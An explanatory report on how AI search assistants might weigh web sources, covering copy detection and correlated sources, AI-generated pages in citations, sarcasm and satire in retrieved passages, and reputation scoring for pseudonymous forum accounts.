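
Copy detection needs sources that answer many of the same questions, but only 2,916 of about 385,000 pairs of bookshops had at least ten books in common. It can also fail when copiers disguise their copying. In a simulation with 25 honest sources, 1,000 falsifiers who copied everything from one another could not get a single false value accepted. When they copied only half of their other answers and picked the rest at random, six falsifiers were enough to get a false value accepted.

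### The effective number of sources

A rough measure of what a group's agreement is worth is the effective number of sources:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of sources and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The correlation is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Ten pages with a correlation of 0.8 count as 10/8.2, or about 1.2, independent sources.

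*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of an average. If each source is right with probability p, the average of n correlated sources has variance p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, and the average of k independent ones has variance p(1 − p)/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number.

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.8 even a million pages count as no more than 1.25 independent pages. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached a similar result for sources that give numerical estimates. Errors can also be correlated without copying. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula to nine language models from seven families and finds that they count as about two independent models.

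If ten independent pages, each with reliability 0.7, agree on a yes/no question, the odds in favour of their answer are nearly 4,800 to one. If copying reduces those pages to 1.2 effective sources, the odds are roughly 2.8 to one, a probability of 0.74, which is only slightly higher than the 0.7 a single page would give.

The formula describes an unweighted vote, which can waste information. Suppose nine of the ten pages are copies of one another and the tenth is independent. Of the 45 pairs, 36 have a correlation of 1 and nine have a correlation of 0, which averages 0.8, so the effective number is again 1.2. But an assistant that recognized the copies could merge them and have two independent sources. Identifying the copies is therefore more useful than knowing the average correlation between pages.

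Copies also add no new information. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), giving models up to five copies of a document instead of one made little difference to how often they answered correctly.

### How copies arise on the web

Much copying is an ordinary part of publishing. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017–2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. This is a lower bound, partly because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and so missed many matching articles. They sorted 150 of the detected pairs by cause. News agency stories accounted for 52 pairs, sharing between outlets with the same owner for 40, other licensed content for 22, press releases for eight and republishing by an aggregator for one. The remaining 27 were false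 matches caused by shared boilerplate, such as login pages.

False stories also spread through copying. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) gives the examples of a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines. Some copying is deliberate propaganda, as with the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material.

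Circular citation is harder to notice because every page appears to have a reference. Suppose an online encyclopedia gives a wrong founding date for a company, with no source. A reporter copies the date, and an editor later cites the reporter's article in the encyclopedia entry. Each page now supports the other, although neither author has seen any evidence for the date.

Working assistants cite these copies in their answers. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All had passed an automatic check for correctness. Of these, 33.2% cited several pages whose support for the main claim came from the same origin, which the researchers call an "evidence root". A reader counting the citations would have overestimated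 the support for these answers.

### Why machine rewriting hides copies

A common way of finding copied articles is to compare their wording, which a language model can change in seconds. The detector that Metales and colleagues used splits each article into overlapping five-word sequences and links two articles if they share at least 60% of the distinct sequences in the pair combined. It found 92% of reprints edited as a newspaper might, with the agency credit and first line removed and the last 30% cut. The researchers then had three language models rewrite 200 articles each, told to keep every fact, name and number, and the detector found none of the 600 rewrites.

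The 2009 method compares answers instead of wording, so it could still link a reworded article to the original if both give the same wrong date. But a rewriting model may correct the rare error that would have exposed the copying, or introduce new errors. With the settings above, each new difference divides the odds of copying by five. A newly created site will also have few answers to compare.

Metales and colleagues therefore tried a test that measures, for two similar reports, the share of names, dates, figures and quotations in the later one that are absent from the earlier one. If the share is below 40%, the test flags the later report as a copy. It flagged between 81% and 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. When the researchers told a model to add invented details, the test flagged 74% of the rewrites.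 It flagged only 17% of 63 real articles that journalists had based on the same source as an earlier report, probably because journalists add names and figures of their own.

Missing even a few copies can matter, since each missed copy looks like a new source. If a detector finds 92% of copies and its misses are independent, there is a 57% chance that it will miss at least one of ten, and the chance rises with more copies. In practice the misses may cluster. When the researchers generated 20 sets of ten rewrites, the test based on names and numbers missed at least one copy in 15% of the sets, compared with the 46% expected if misses were independent. Neither detector can find outlets that agree on a lie and write it up separately. A missed copy can also influence the model reading it, because some language models are more likely to accept repeated claims.

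### AI-generated pages among the citations

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, measured how often search assistants cite AI-generated pages. They put 712 English queries about politics, health and the environment, originally written by people, to the web versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract the text of 19,154, and Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, classed about 16% of those pages as AI-generated.

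| Assistant | Share of its cited pages classed as AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

Before the audit, the researchers tested Pangram on 200 human-written texts, and it flagged none. It missed about 31% of 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had reported as AI-generated. The 16% figure is therefore probably too low, and the true figure would be about 23% if Pangram missed the same share of the cited pages. This estimate is uncertain because nobody confirmed that all 105 articles were machine-written, and news articles may be easier or harder to classify than other pages.

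The audit did not test whether the AI-generated pages were false or copied. Some may be accurate, and a person may have checked them. But pages written by the same model can share its errors without the sites copying each other, as the Llama agents did when they outvoted better ones in Berti-Equille's experiment. There is also usually little record to compare. The 25 most-cited sites supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages, and 59.1% of all cited sites appeared just once.

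### When the copier checks first

One objection to discounting copies is that a careful copier adds information. An editor who verifies a story before reprinting it gives readers another reason to believe it.

In principle, a repeated claim is more likely to be true if the person repeating it checked it first, and the value of the check can be calculated. Suppose a forum post has a 0.6 probability of being true, and a blogger who checks such posts repeats 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. Seeing the post on the blog multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.9/0.3 = 3, which raises the probability to 0.82. If the blogger only asks whether a post sounds plausible, and so repeats 90% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones, the probability rises to just 0.63, and if the blogger repeats every post, it stays at 0.6.

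To use this calculation, an assistant would need to know how often the blogger rejects false posts, but rejected posts leave no trace on the blog. A post that the blogger checked before copying also looks the same as one copied without checking. Corrections and additions are easier to see, and Dong and colleagues treat any value that the copier has changed or added as an independent contribution.

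Copiers can also add information by choosing accurate sources to copy, but the AbeBooks data gives little sign that they do. The ten most-copied bookshops had an estimated average accuracy of 0.75, and some were close to 0.55. A plain vote among these ten got 58% of the author lists right, against 71% for a vote among all the bookshops. The ten were much larger than the rest, with an average of 460 books each against 28, so the copiers may have been choosing by size.

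The check must also be independent of the claim's original source. If the blogger searches for the claim and accepts three more copies of the same forum post as confirmation, a widely copied false claim will pass as easily as a true one.

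## Sarcasm and satire

Truth discovery and copy detection both assume that people mean the claims they post, an assumption that fails for jokes. Whoever posted the glue advice was probably not mistaken about glue, so counting the post as an error would reveal little about how often that person is right when serious.

### What the author wants the audience to believe

The same false sentence can be sarcasm, satire, parody, a hoax or a lie, depending on what its author wants the audience to believe.

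| Kind of statement | Does the author believe the literal words? | What the author wants the audience to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere testimony | Yes | The literal words |
| Sarcasm | No | Often the opposite, or that someone deserves mockery |
| Satire | No | The criticism or comic point behind an invented or exaggerated report |
| Parody | No | That the author is imitating a known person, style or publication |
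| Hoax | No | The literal words, often until the author reveals the trick |
| Lie | No | The literal words |

These kinds overlap. The Onion, for example, publishes satire as a parody newspaper. Reliability judgments should depend most on whether the author expects the audience to see through the statement. A joker expects this, so a joke is weak evidence about the accuracy of the same person's serious posts, whereas a lie is meant to be believed and is a reason to doubt everything else the person has posted. Trolling falls in between, because a troll may want a forum's regular members to laugh and newcomers to believe the post.

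Deadpan posts are hard to identify because they lack the exaggeration and punctuation that usually mark a joke. They are still jokes because the writer expects readers to notice, but the evidence of that intention is mostly outside the text. General knowledge is enough to recognize the joke when the claim is absurd. But on an obscure question, such as which way to turn a valve on an old boiler, a deadpan wrong answer and an honest mistake could have identical wording.

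People find deadpan difficult too. For *Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators sorted lines from television dialogue into seven types of sarcasm. Agreement was 55% on deadpan lines, compared with 87% on self-deprecating ones and 95% on lines that were not sarcastic. Some of the disagreement was about the type of sarcasm, not whether the line was sarcastic.

Satire republished without its label raises a different difficulty, because the writer and the publisher may have different intentions. For example, a geological software company republished the Onion's article on eating rocks. If its staff posted it to amuse customers, they were passing on a joke, but if they had believed it, they would have been giving sincere but mistaken testimony. A search engine would find the same words in either case. The company's accuracy on other subjects is relevant only if its staff were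 vouching for the article.

### How jokes distort a reliability estimate

Suppose a forum user answers yes/no questions and is right 90% of the time when serious. In 30% of posts the user is sarcastic and writes the opposite of what he or she believes, so the literal words of those posts are true only 10% of the time. To a reader who takes everything literally, the user's reliability is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

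In a weighted vote, this lowers the user's weight from 2.20 to 0.66, less than a third of what the serious posts deserve.

Suppose a detector is added that removes 80% of the sarcastic posts and, by mistake, 10% of the sincere ones. Out of 100 posts, 63 sincere and 6 sarcastic ones remain. On average, 57.3 of those 69 are literally true, or about 83%.

The reader could also reverse the flagged posts, taking "yes" as "no", instead of dropping them. This keeps all 100 posts, but 7 of the 31 flagged posts were sincere, and reversing those 7 turns answers that were mostly right into wrong ones.

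| What the reader does | Posts used, out of 100 | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Takes every post literally | 100 | 66% |
| Drops the flagged posts | 69 | 83% |
| Reverses the flagged posts | 100 | 80% |
| Drops all the sarcastic posts and no others | 70 | 90% |

The detector is much less useful when sarcasm is rare. If only 1% of posts are sarcastic, then among 10,000 posts it flags 80 of the 100 sarcastic ones and 990 of the 9,900 sincere ones, so only about 7% of the flagged posts (80 of 1,070) are sarcastic. Dropping the flagged posts raises reliability from 89.2% to 89.8% but discards more than a tenth of all posts. For a rare query, one of the discarded posts might be the only good answer.

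An assistant can avoid the choice between keeping and dropping a post by working with a probability. If q is the probability that the post is sarcastic and a is the author's reliability when serious, the literal claim is true with probability

a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q

When q is one half, the result is one half whatever a is. A post that is as likely to be sarcastic as sincere therefore provides no evidence on a yes/no question, even if its author is never wrong when serious.

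Reversing a sarcastic post's claim gives the right answer only when there are two possible answers. Suppose a question has eleven equally likely answers, and someone who knows the right one jokingly gives a wrong one. Recognizing the joke rules out that answer and raises the probability of each of the other ten from 9.1% to 10%. A reader who recognizes the glue post as a joke learns not to use glue, but still doesn't know how to keep the cheese on the pizza.

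Sarcastic posts can contain true statements. Someone who thanks a manufacturer for a "wonderful" valve that leaked after two days is being sarcastic about the valve's quality but is probably sincere about the leak. Dropping the whole post would lose a useful report.

### Labels from authors and from readers

To train or test a sarcasm detector, researchers need posts whose authors' intentions are known. Reddit users sometimes end a sarcastic comment with the tag "/s", and *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm* (2017) uses these tags as labels in its corpus, SARC. The researchers checked 500 tagged and 500 untagged comments by hand. In 1% of the tagged comments, "/s" was part of the sentence rather than a label, and 2% of the untagged comments were clearly sarcastic.

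Untagged sarcasm made up 2% of the comments, and only 0.25% had a tag, so untagged sarcasm was about eight times as common as tagged sarcasm. *Representing Social Media Users for Sarcasm Detection* (2018) estimates that the tags capture about 11% of sarcastic comments. That figure depends on ten comments out of 500, so the true share could plausibly be from 6% to 19%. The tagged comments are also unusual, because people tend to add the tag when they think readers might otherwise miss the sarcasm and leave it off when they want to stay deadpan.

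SARC also has a balanced version of 257,082 comments, half of them sarcastic. On data like this, 89% of the alarms from the detector described above would be correct, compared with 7% when sarcasm makes up 1% of posts. A high score on balanced data can therefore overstate how well the detector would perform on ordinary web pages.

Another way to label posts is to ask readers. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) distinguishes intended sarcasm, which the author means, from perceived sarcasm, which a reader sees. The two can differ when the author and reader have different backgrounds. *iSarcasm* (2019) measured the difference on tweets labelled by their authors. Three other people then labelled each tweet in the test set, and the researchers took the majority label.

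| | Readers said sarcastic | Readers said not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Author did not | 50 | 322 |

The readers caught 70% of the sarcastic tweets and wrongly flagged 13% of the others, which is worse on both counts than the imaginary detector above. Of the tweets they considered sarcastic, 45% were not meant that way. If 1% of posts were sarcastic, only about one in twenty of the posts they flagged would be sarcastic. The readers also often disagreed with one another. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.36 and 0.39 for each pair of readers.

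*iSarcasm* concludes that researchers should not trust sarcasm labels from third parties. For a retrieval assistant, the author's label is the better target, because whether a post is testimony depends on what its author meant. Readers' labels are still useful because they indicate how much of that intention is visible in the text. If three readers miss the sarcasm, the text may not contain enough information for a model to detect it either.

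*Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024) introduces the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, which includes sarcasm ratings from both writers and readers. Participants typed replies to a series of situations and then rated the sarcasm in their own replies from 1 to 6. In one part of the study, 360 other people rated the replies of 60 participants. Unlike a yes/no label, a scale can also record that a reply was half joking.

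### Language models as detectors

*RAM-SD* (2026) describes language models as the strongest sarcasm detectors available, but notes that they are sensitive to prompt wording and have trouble with cultural nuance. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, describe a study in which GPT-4 judged sentiment, emotional intensity and political stance about as well as people, but had difficulty with sarcasm.

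Gao and colleagues gave five models the television dialogue and asked them to name the type of sarcasm, if any. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to reason step by step, was the most accurate at 57%. When uncertain, the models tended to answer "not sarcastic" or "deadpan". A prompt that asked about the emotions in the scene raised Claude's accuracy on deadpan lines from 33% to 50%, but lowered its accuracy on lines that were not sarcastic from 91% to 66%. It labelled about a third of those lines as some kind of sarcasm, which would be a serious problem on the web, where most posts are sincere.

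Other tests only measure whether a model can detect sarcasm. *MuSAG* (Scott, Züfle and Niehues, 2025) contains 214 statements from German television shows known for their sarcasm. Given only the transcript, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reached an F1 score of 83, averaged over the sarcastic and non-sarcastic statements. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 82, and random guessing scored 52. Human annotators got the most information from the sound of the voice, which a written post lacks.

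Scott and colleagues also found that the models did worse when given up to 15 seconds of what came before each statement, so extra context does not always help. But the experiment used the lead-ins to lines on a comedy show. It did not test context like the replies under a forum post, where other people have already reacted to the joke.

The highest scores come from ContentBench, a set of 1,000 short posts about academic research. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) asked 59 models, chosen mainly for their low cost, to sort the posts into sarcastic critique, genuine critique, genuine praise, neutral questions and statements of procedure. The ten best models matched the reference labels on 97% to 99.8% of the posts. Half of the posts are "hard sarcasm", sarcastic posts that the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had misclassified, and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized all 500 of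 them.

However, language models both wrote and labelled these posts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote half, with instructions to make them easy for people to interpret but difficult for a typical language model. The same two models and Claude Opus 4.1 then labelled each post separately. Haman kept only the posts on which all three agreed, and checked the final labels himself. The scores measure agreement with other models' interpretations, because no human author meant the posts sarcastically.

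The sarcastic posts also contain the clues needed to recognize the sarcasm. One lavishly praises a classroom trial that improved results by 0.8 points on a 100-point test. The mismatch suggests mockery even to someone who knows nothing about the writer. Many of the tweets that readers misjudged in *iSarcasm* would probably have failed ContentBench's requirement of unanimous agreement.

The models might also have scored well because they share tendencies with the models that wrote and labelled the posts. The top four are all from Google, as is Gemini 2.5 Pro. But models from Zhipu, Alibaba and Meta also scored above 98%, so a shared family is unlikely to explain most of the result.

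ContentBench is good evidence that capable models can recognize sarcasm when the text makes it clear, but it also shows large differences between models. On the balanced half of the benchmark, the 59 models recognized an average of 52% of the sarcastic posts. Only 11 models correctly classified the post about the classroom trial, and the others took it for genuine praise. Llama 3.2 3B, which can run on an ordinary computer, recognized only 4% of the hard set. An assistant that filters its search results with a small model could therefore miss sarcasm that its main model would have caught.

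Even an excellent sarcasm detector would raise many false alarms where sarcasm is rare. If 1% of posts were sarcastic, and a detector flagged all of them along with 1% of the sincere posts, about half of the flagged posts would be sincere.

### Sarcastic passages in retrieval

An assistant must both recognize sarcasm and answer the user's question from the pages it has found. Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional RAG LLMs*, tested this with factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and passages from Wikipedia. They used five language models to rewrite the passages sarcastically in two ways. One version kept the facts. For the other, a model first changed the facts, including the answer to the question if the passage contained it, and then made the result sarcastic.

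The researchers compared four corpora, giving the model ten passages for each question:

- **Original:** the neutral Wikipedia passages.
- **True sarcasm:** a factually correct sarcastic version of every passage.
- **Distorted, placed by hand:** the original passages, with a distorted sarcastic passage inserted before each of the first two correct ones. True sarcastic versions also replaced 20% of the passages that did not contain the answer.
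- **Distorted, found by search:** the ten best matches after the researchers added the distorted sarcastic passages to the searchable collection.

The table gives the share of questions that each model answered correctly from the original passages, using an ordinary prompt, and the change in percentage points with each of the other corpora:

| Model | Original | Change with true sarcasm | Change with distorted, placed by hand | Change with distorted, found by search |
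|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.6% | −0.2 | −4.2 | −4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.9% | −2.0 | −5.9 | −4.7 |
| Mistral 8B | 46.3% | 0.0 | −5.9 | −5.0 |
| Mistral Large | 46.4% | +0.6 | −2.5 | −2.0 |

True sarcastic passages changed accuracy little, from a loss of 2.0 percentage points to a gain of 0.6. Distorted sarcastic passages lowered accuracy by 2.0 to 5.9 points.

These results do not separate the effect of sarcasm from the effect of falsehood, because the table has no condition with distorted passages in a neutral tone. If neutral falsehoods had harmed the answers more than sarcastic ones, that would suggest that sarcasm made the models rely less on a passage. Equal harm would mean that the tone probably had no effect. The study used distorted neutral passages to test a sarcasm detector, but it does not report how well the models answered questions from them.

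In a follow-up, *Reading with Intent*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) trained a model to rewrite passages in a neutral tone and tested the effect on two Llama 2 and two Qwen2 models. Rewriting true sarcastic passages raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points, while rewriting distorted ones changed average accuracy by less than half a point. This is indirect evidence that the models had not been using sarcasm as a warning, because removing such a warning should have made them more likely to accept the false answers.

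That comparison is only approximate. Results for individual models ranged from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 4.5. The system also still gave the models tags for each passage's original tone, so the rewriting did not remove every cue to that tone.

Neutral rewriting could also make real jokes more dangerous. In one example from the 2024 experiments, a sarcastic Reddit comment mocks the price of a computer at Best Buy, but the rewritten version states only that the computer costs $1999.99. The same process could turn the glue joke into a plain cooking instruction.

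Llama 2 7B's accuracy was 41.4% when the distorted passage came before the correct one and 45.5% when it came after, which is almost the same as with no distorted passages. Much of the drop in accuracy in the hand-placed condition may therefore come from putting the false answer first.

Reichman and colleagues also prompted the models to consider each passage's tone and intention, and tagged each passage as sarcastic or not. This combination raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy by 1.5 to 6.8 points. Its accuracy rose by 3.4 points even on the original passages, so sarcasm does not explain all of the improvement. The larger Llama model's accuracy fell by 2.0 to 3.3 points across all four corpora, and the Mistral models' accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points.

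Tags without the special prompt raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy by 2.4 and 1.6 points on the two distorted corpora and made almost no difference on the others. This suggests that labelling sarcasm can help, but the tag was also a strong hint about which passages to distrust, because sarcastic passages in the distorted corpora were far more likely to be false than neutral ones. This pattern may not hold on the web, where a sarcastic review could be more accurate than a sincere advertisement.

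The researchers trained a detector on SARC to produce the tags automatically. The detector was right about 97% of the time on 40,000 passages, including neutral distorted ones. People did much worse on the tweets in *iSarcasm*, so the artificial sarcasm was probably unusually easy to spot. The researchers plan to create passages that are harder to distinguish.

The sarcastic passages made up 4.5% of the expanded collection but between 9.7% and 16.2% of the top results, depending on the retrieval system. They were made from passages already retrieved for the test questions, so they were more likely to be relevant than a typical Wikipedia passage. Their over-representation therefore does not show that search engines favour sarcasm.

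The models in these experiments are old. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the version of Mistral Large from November 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current assistant would make the same errors. The passages also differ from many jokes on the web because they began as encyclopedia text, and the hand-placed corpus always had a correct passage beside the false one. A forum joke may not be based on any factual text, and there may be no correct page on the same subject.

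### Satire in assistants' answers

Journalists in the 2025 EBU and BBC study found assistants using real satire as evidence. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, its answer relied on "Charline Explodes the Facts", a satirical radio segment. Gemini repeated a lewd joke about Musk's arm as if it were news, and altered the wording of another line while presenting it as a direct quotation. The journalist who assessed the answer objected that it attributed false information to Radio France without mentioning that the source was humorous.

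Perplexity made a similar error when the Dutch public broadcasters NOS and NPO asked the same question. According to the study's companion guide, the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), the assistant linked to De Speld, a Dutch satirical news site, without explaining what kind of site it was. In Perplexity's answer about Tesla, the satirical column supplied the claim that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can provoke hostile reactions.

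The study does not report how often assistants misused satire, so these cases cannot be used to estimate an error rate. The journalists had asked the assistants to use material from the journalists' own organisations where possible, which may have made Gemini more likely to use a comedy segment from Radio France than a news report from another outlet.

A list of satirical websites would have caught De Speld, but not the Radio France segment, because the broadcaster also publishes serious news. It also would have missed the Onion article on the geological company's website. An assistant would need to label these two items individually, and each label would have to stay with the text when the system copies it or splits it into chunks.

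Even when a source is correctly labeled as satire, an assistant must still decide how to use its content. The Radio France segment was a joke about a real event, and a satirical column about Tesla may express its author's sincere opinion. An assistant could reasonably cite either to show what satirists were saying, but it would need a different source to establish what Musk did or how most people regard Tesla owners.

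## Pseudonymous accounts and their track records

A sincere post can still come from someone who knows little about boilers. To judge how often its author is right, a reader needs to see the author's earlier claims, which on a forum are usually posted under an invented name.

Named testimony comes from an identifiable person. Pseudonymous testimony appears under a lasting name, such as a forum username, that is not tied to a known person. Anonymous testimony has no lasting name.

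| Testimony | Track record | What the author could lose | Can a reader question the author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | Yes, if the reader can find the person's earlier claims | Job, friends, money and reputation | Usually |
| Pseudonymous | Yes, under the same username | The account's standing | Only through the account |
| Anonymous | No | Little, unless someone identifies the author | No |

A review signed "John Smith" with no other details is close to anonymous, because readers can't tell which John Smith wrote it or whether the name is real. Readers can check far more about someone who has answered plumbing questions under the same username for ten years.

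### How often assistants cite forums

Recent studies differ on the share of citations that go to forums, partly because their questions differed. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) collected 396,188 citations over 90 days and found that Reddit alone accounted for 13% of the pages Gemini cited. ChatGPT sent 64% of its citations to companies' own websites, which left less room for forums.

*From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) sorted citations by type of site. Official, news and specialist sites made up about 87% of the citations from both ChatGPT and Google, and 79% of those from Perplexity. Forums therefore made up at most about 13% for ChatGPT and Google and 21% for Perplexity, though reddit.com was still the third most cited domain.

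A citation does not show how much of the answer came from the cited page. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarizes an audit of 11,000 real queries in which the social media pages cited by Google's AI Overviews were under-represented in the text of the overviews. All these figures are averages over many queries, but for an obscure repair question, forum threads may be nearly all there is to cite.

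### Why a pseudonym might deserve less weight

The argument for discounting pseudonymous testimony has three premises:

1. People take more care over a statement when they would pay for getting it wrong.
2. A false statement costs a pseudonymous author less than a named one.
3. Readers cannot question the person behind a pseudonym or check that person's qualifications and interests.

Online markets provide some support for the first premise. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, cite two studies in which negative comments about sellers lowered those sellers' prices, at least for some products. They also mention a seller who, after a mix-up, sent the buyer a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked the buyer not to leave a negative comment. Sellers evidently cared about their records, although discouraging a negative comment in this way would have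 made that seller's record less informative.

But people can also suffer for telling the truth. Friedman and Resnick note that anonymity benefits whistle-blowers, political dissidents and people with stigmatized illnesses. An engineer who knows that a valve is faulty may be willing to explain the fault only under a pseudonym.

The second premise is strong for an account opened yesterday but much weaker for one that its owner has spent ten years building up. Brennan and Pettit (2004), in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet*, argue that the desire for esteem still influences people who use pseudonyms, though they accept that someone can escape a bad reputation by changing names. Ford and Strauss, computer scientists at MIT, likewise attribute most failures of accountability to disposable names rather than to anonymity itself.

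The third premise is true, but it applies almost as much to a real name that nobody has verified. A named heating engineer on a professional register deserves more initial trust than an unknown username. But a long record under a pseudonym can be good evidence, while an assistant has little to judge by when it finds an unfamiliar name at the bottom of a web page.

### The beta reputation formula

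Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, give a simple way to turn a record into a probability. They designed it for online markets, where buyers rate sellers. If an account has r good outcomes and s bad ones, its expected reliability is

E = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

Seven good outcomes and one bad one give 8/10, or 0.8, because the formula adds one imaginary outcome of each kind, as in the boiler example. This corresponds to a Beta(1,1) prior, which treats every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

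An assistant that knows something about a forum can use a more informative prior. Beta(a, b) has the same effect as a imaginary right answers and b imaginary wrong ones:

E = (a + r) / (a + b + r + s)

Suppose the prior for the reliability of an account on a repair forum is Beta(7,3). The standard deviation in the table measures the remaining uncertainty about the account's reliability.

| Checked claims | Score from Beta(7,3) | Standard deviation | Score from Beta(1,1) |
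|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7/10 = 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 3 right out of 3 | 10/13 = 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 30 right out of 30 | 37/40 = 0.925 | 0.04 | 0.97 |

Three right answers raise an account's score only a little because a mediocre account often gets that many right. An account with a reliability of 0.7 gets three in a row right 34% of the time, but thirty in a row only about once in 44,000 attempts.

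If an unknown author with a real name also starts at 0.70, the account with thirty right answers should get about three times as much weight in a log-odds vote. Three such authors, working independently, would be needed to outvote the account.

The strength of the prior matters as well as its average. Beta(70,30) also starts at 0.70, but three right answers raise it only to 0.71. That prior would suit a forum where nearly all accounts have a reliability between 0.6 and 0.8. A weaker prior lets scores separate sooner on a forum that mixes experts and jokers.

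Jøsang and Ismail also let old outcomes count for less, by multiplying the earlier counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 each time a new outcome arrives. Suppose an account with thirty right answers then gives five wrong ones, perhaps because someone else now controls it. Its score falls from 0.925 to 0.82 with no forgetting, and from 0.85 to 0.64 with a factor of 0.9. Forgetting makes the score respond faster, but with a factor of 0.9 even an endless perfect record counts as no more than ten answers.

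Someone still has to determine which answers were right before the formula can be applied. In a market, the buyer knows whether the parcel arrived, but many readers of repair advice never try it, and those who do may not report back.

### Weighting sources with few claims

Li, Li and colleagues (2014), in *A Confidence-Aware Approach for Truth Discovery on Long-Tail Data*, object that nobody knows how many imaginary answers to add, and that adding the same number for every source is unfair when some have made two claims and others thousands. Their method instead gives less weight to sources whose accuracy is uncertain, and it does not require known answers.

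The method is easiest to follow with numerical claims, such as city populations. It first guesses the true values, for instance by taking the median claim for each city. It then calculates each source's average squared error and a 95% confidence interval around it. For a source with few claims, this interval is very wide. The method assumes the worst plausible case, the upper end of the interval, and sets the weight to its inverse:

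w ∝ χ² / Σ (claim − estimated truth)²

Here χ² is the 2.5th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the source has claims. Finally, the method takes a weighted average of the claims about each city and can repeat the calculation with these better estimates.

The researchers illustrate the effect with four sources:

| Number of claims | Average squared error | Upper end of interval | Weight using the average | Weight using the upper end |
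|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.484 | 0.939 |
| 200 | 3 | 3.69 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 3.95 | 0.484 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 3 | 118.49 | 0.016 | 0.001 |

A source with two very accurate claims gets slightly less weight than a source with 200 claims whose average squared error is thirty times as large, because two accurate claims could easily be luck.

In a test on quiz questions answered by 38,196 players of a phone app, the method got 4.9% of the answers wrong. The best older method got 8.7% wrong and majority vote 9.8%. But on biographical facts from Wikipedia's edit history, its error rate was 3.61%, compared with 3.66% for majority vote.

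Dropping small sources altogether would be simpler but wasteful. In the city population data, removing every source that made less than 1% as many claims as the largest source discarded a fifth of the claims and left 12% of the questions unanswered.

The method assumes that sources do not copy from one another or make errors on purpose, so it is poorly suited to people who lie or joke. It also compares sources with estimated truths, which may be wrong. *Open Knowledge Enrichment for Long-tail Entities* (2020) uses the same upper bound but first fixes known facts about popular entities as true. An assistant could similarly score a forum account on its answers to common questions and use that score to judge its answer to a rare one. This would work only if the account is about as accurate on both.

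### Cheap new names

A bad record is useful only if its owner can't abandon it. With the Beta(7,3) prior, an account with three right answers and seven wrong ones has a score of 0.50. Its owner can get back to 0.70 by registering a new name.

Friedman and Resnick study this problem with a model in which strangers meet at random and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. In a single meeting, a player always gains more by cheating, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. When names are permanent, players can keep everyone honest by punishing known cheats, but a cheat who can freely change names can return as a newcomer.

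Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have built up a record. This discourages people from changing names, but honest newcomers are treated poorly too. Friedman and Resnick prove that if there are a few malicious players or occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better.

The equivalent for an assistant is to give new accounts a low starting score. If they began with Beta(3,7), which has a mean of 0.30, the account with three right answers and seven wrong ones would also score 0.30, so its owner would gain nothing by registering again. But an honest newcomer would need 14 right answers in a row to reach 0.70, and someone who joined a forum only to post the solution to an unusual fault would never reach that score.

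Entry fees would also discourage people from changing names, but would exclude some honest users. Friedman and Resnick propose certificates that give each person one permanent pseudonym per community without revealing who the person is. Users would then find it hard to escape a bad record.

### Many accounts run by one person

One person can also use several names at once. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows that this is always possible, except under unrealistic conditions, in networks of computers whose owners do not know one another and where no central authority certifies identities.

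One defence against people running multiple accounts is to make every participant solve a computing puzzle. But someone with ten times the minimum computing power can pass as ten participants, and anyone can pass as more participants if the tests take place at different times. Letting existing members vouch for new ones does not solve the problem either. If five members must vouch for each new account, a person who already controls five accounts can admit any number of others.

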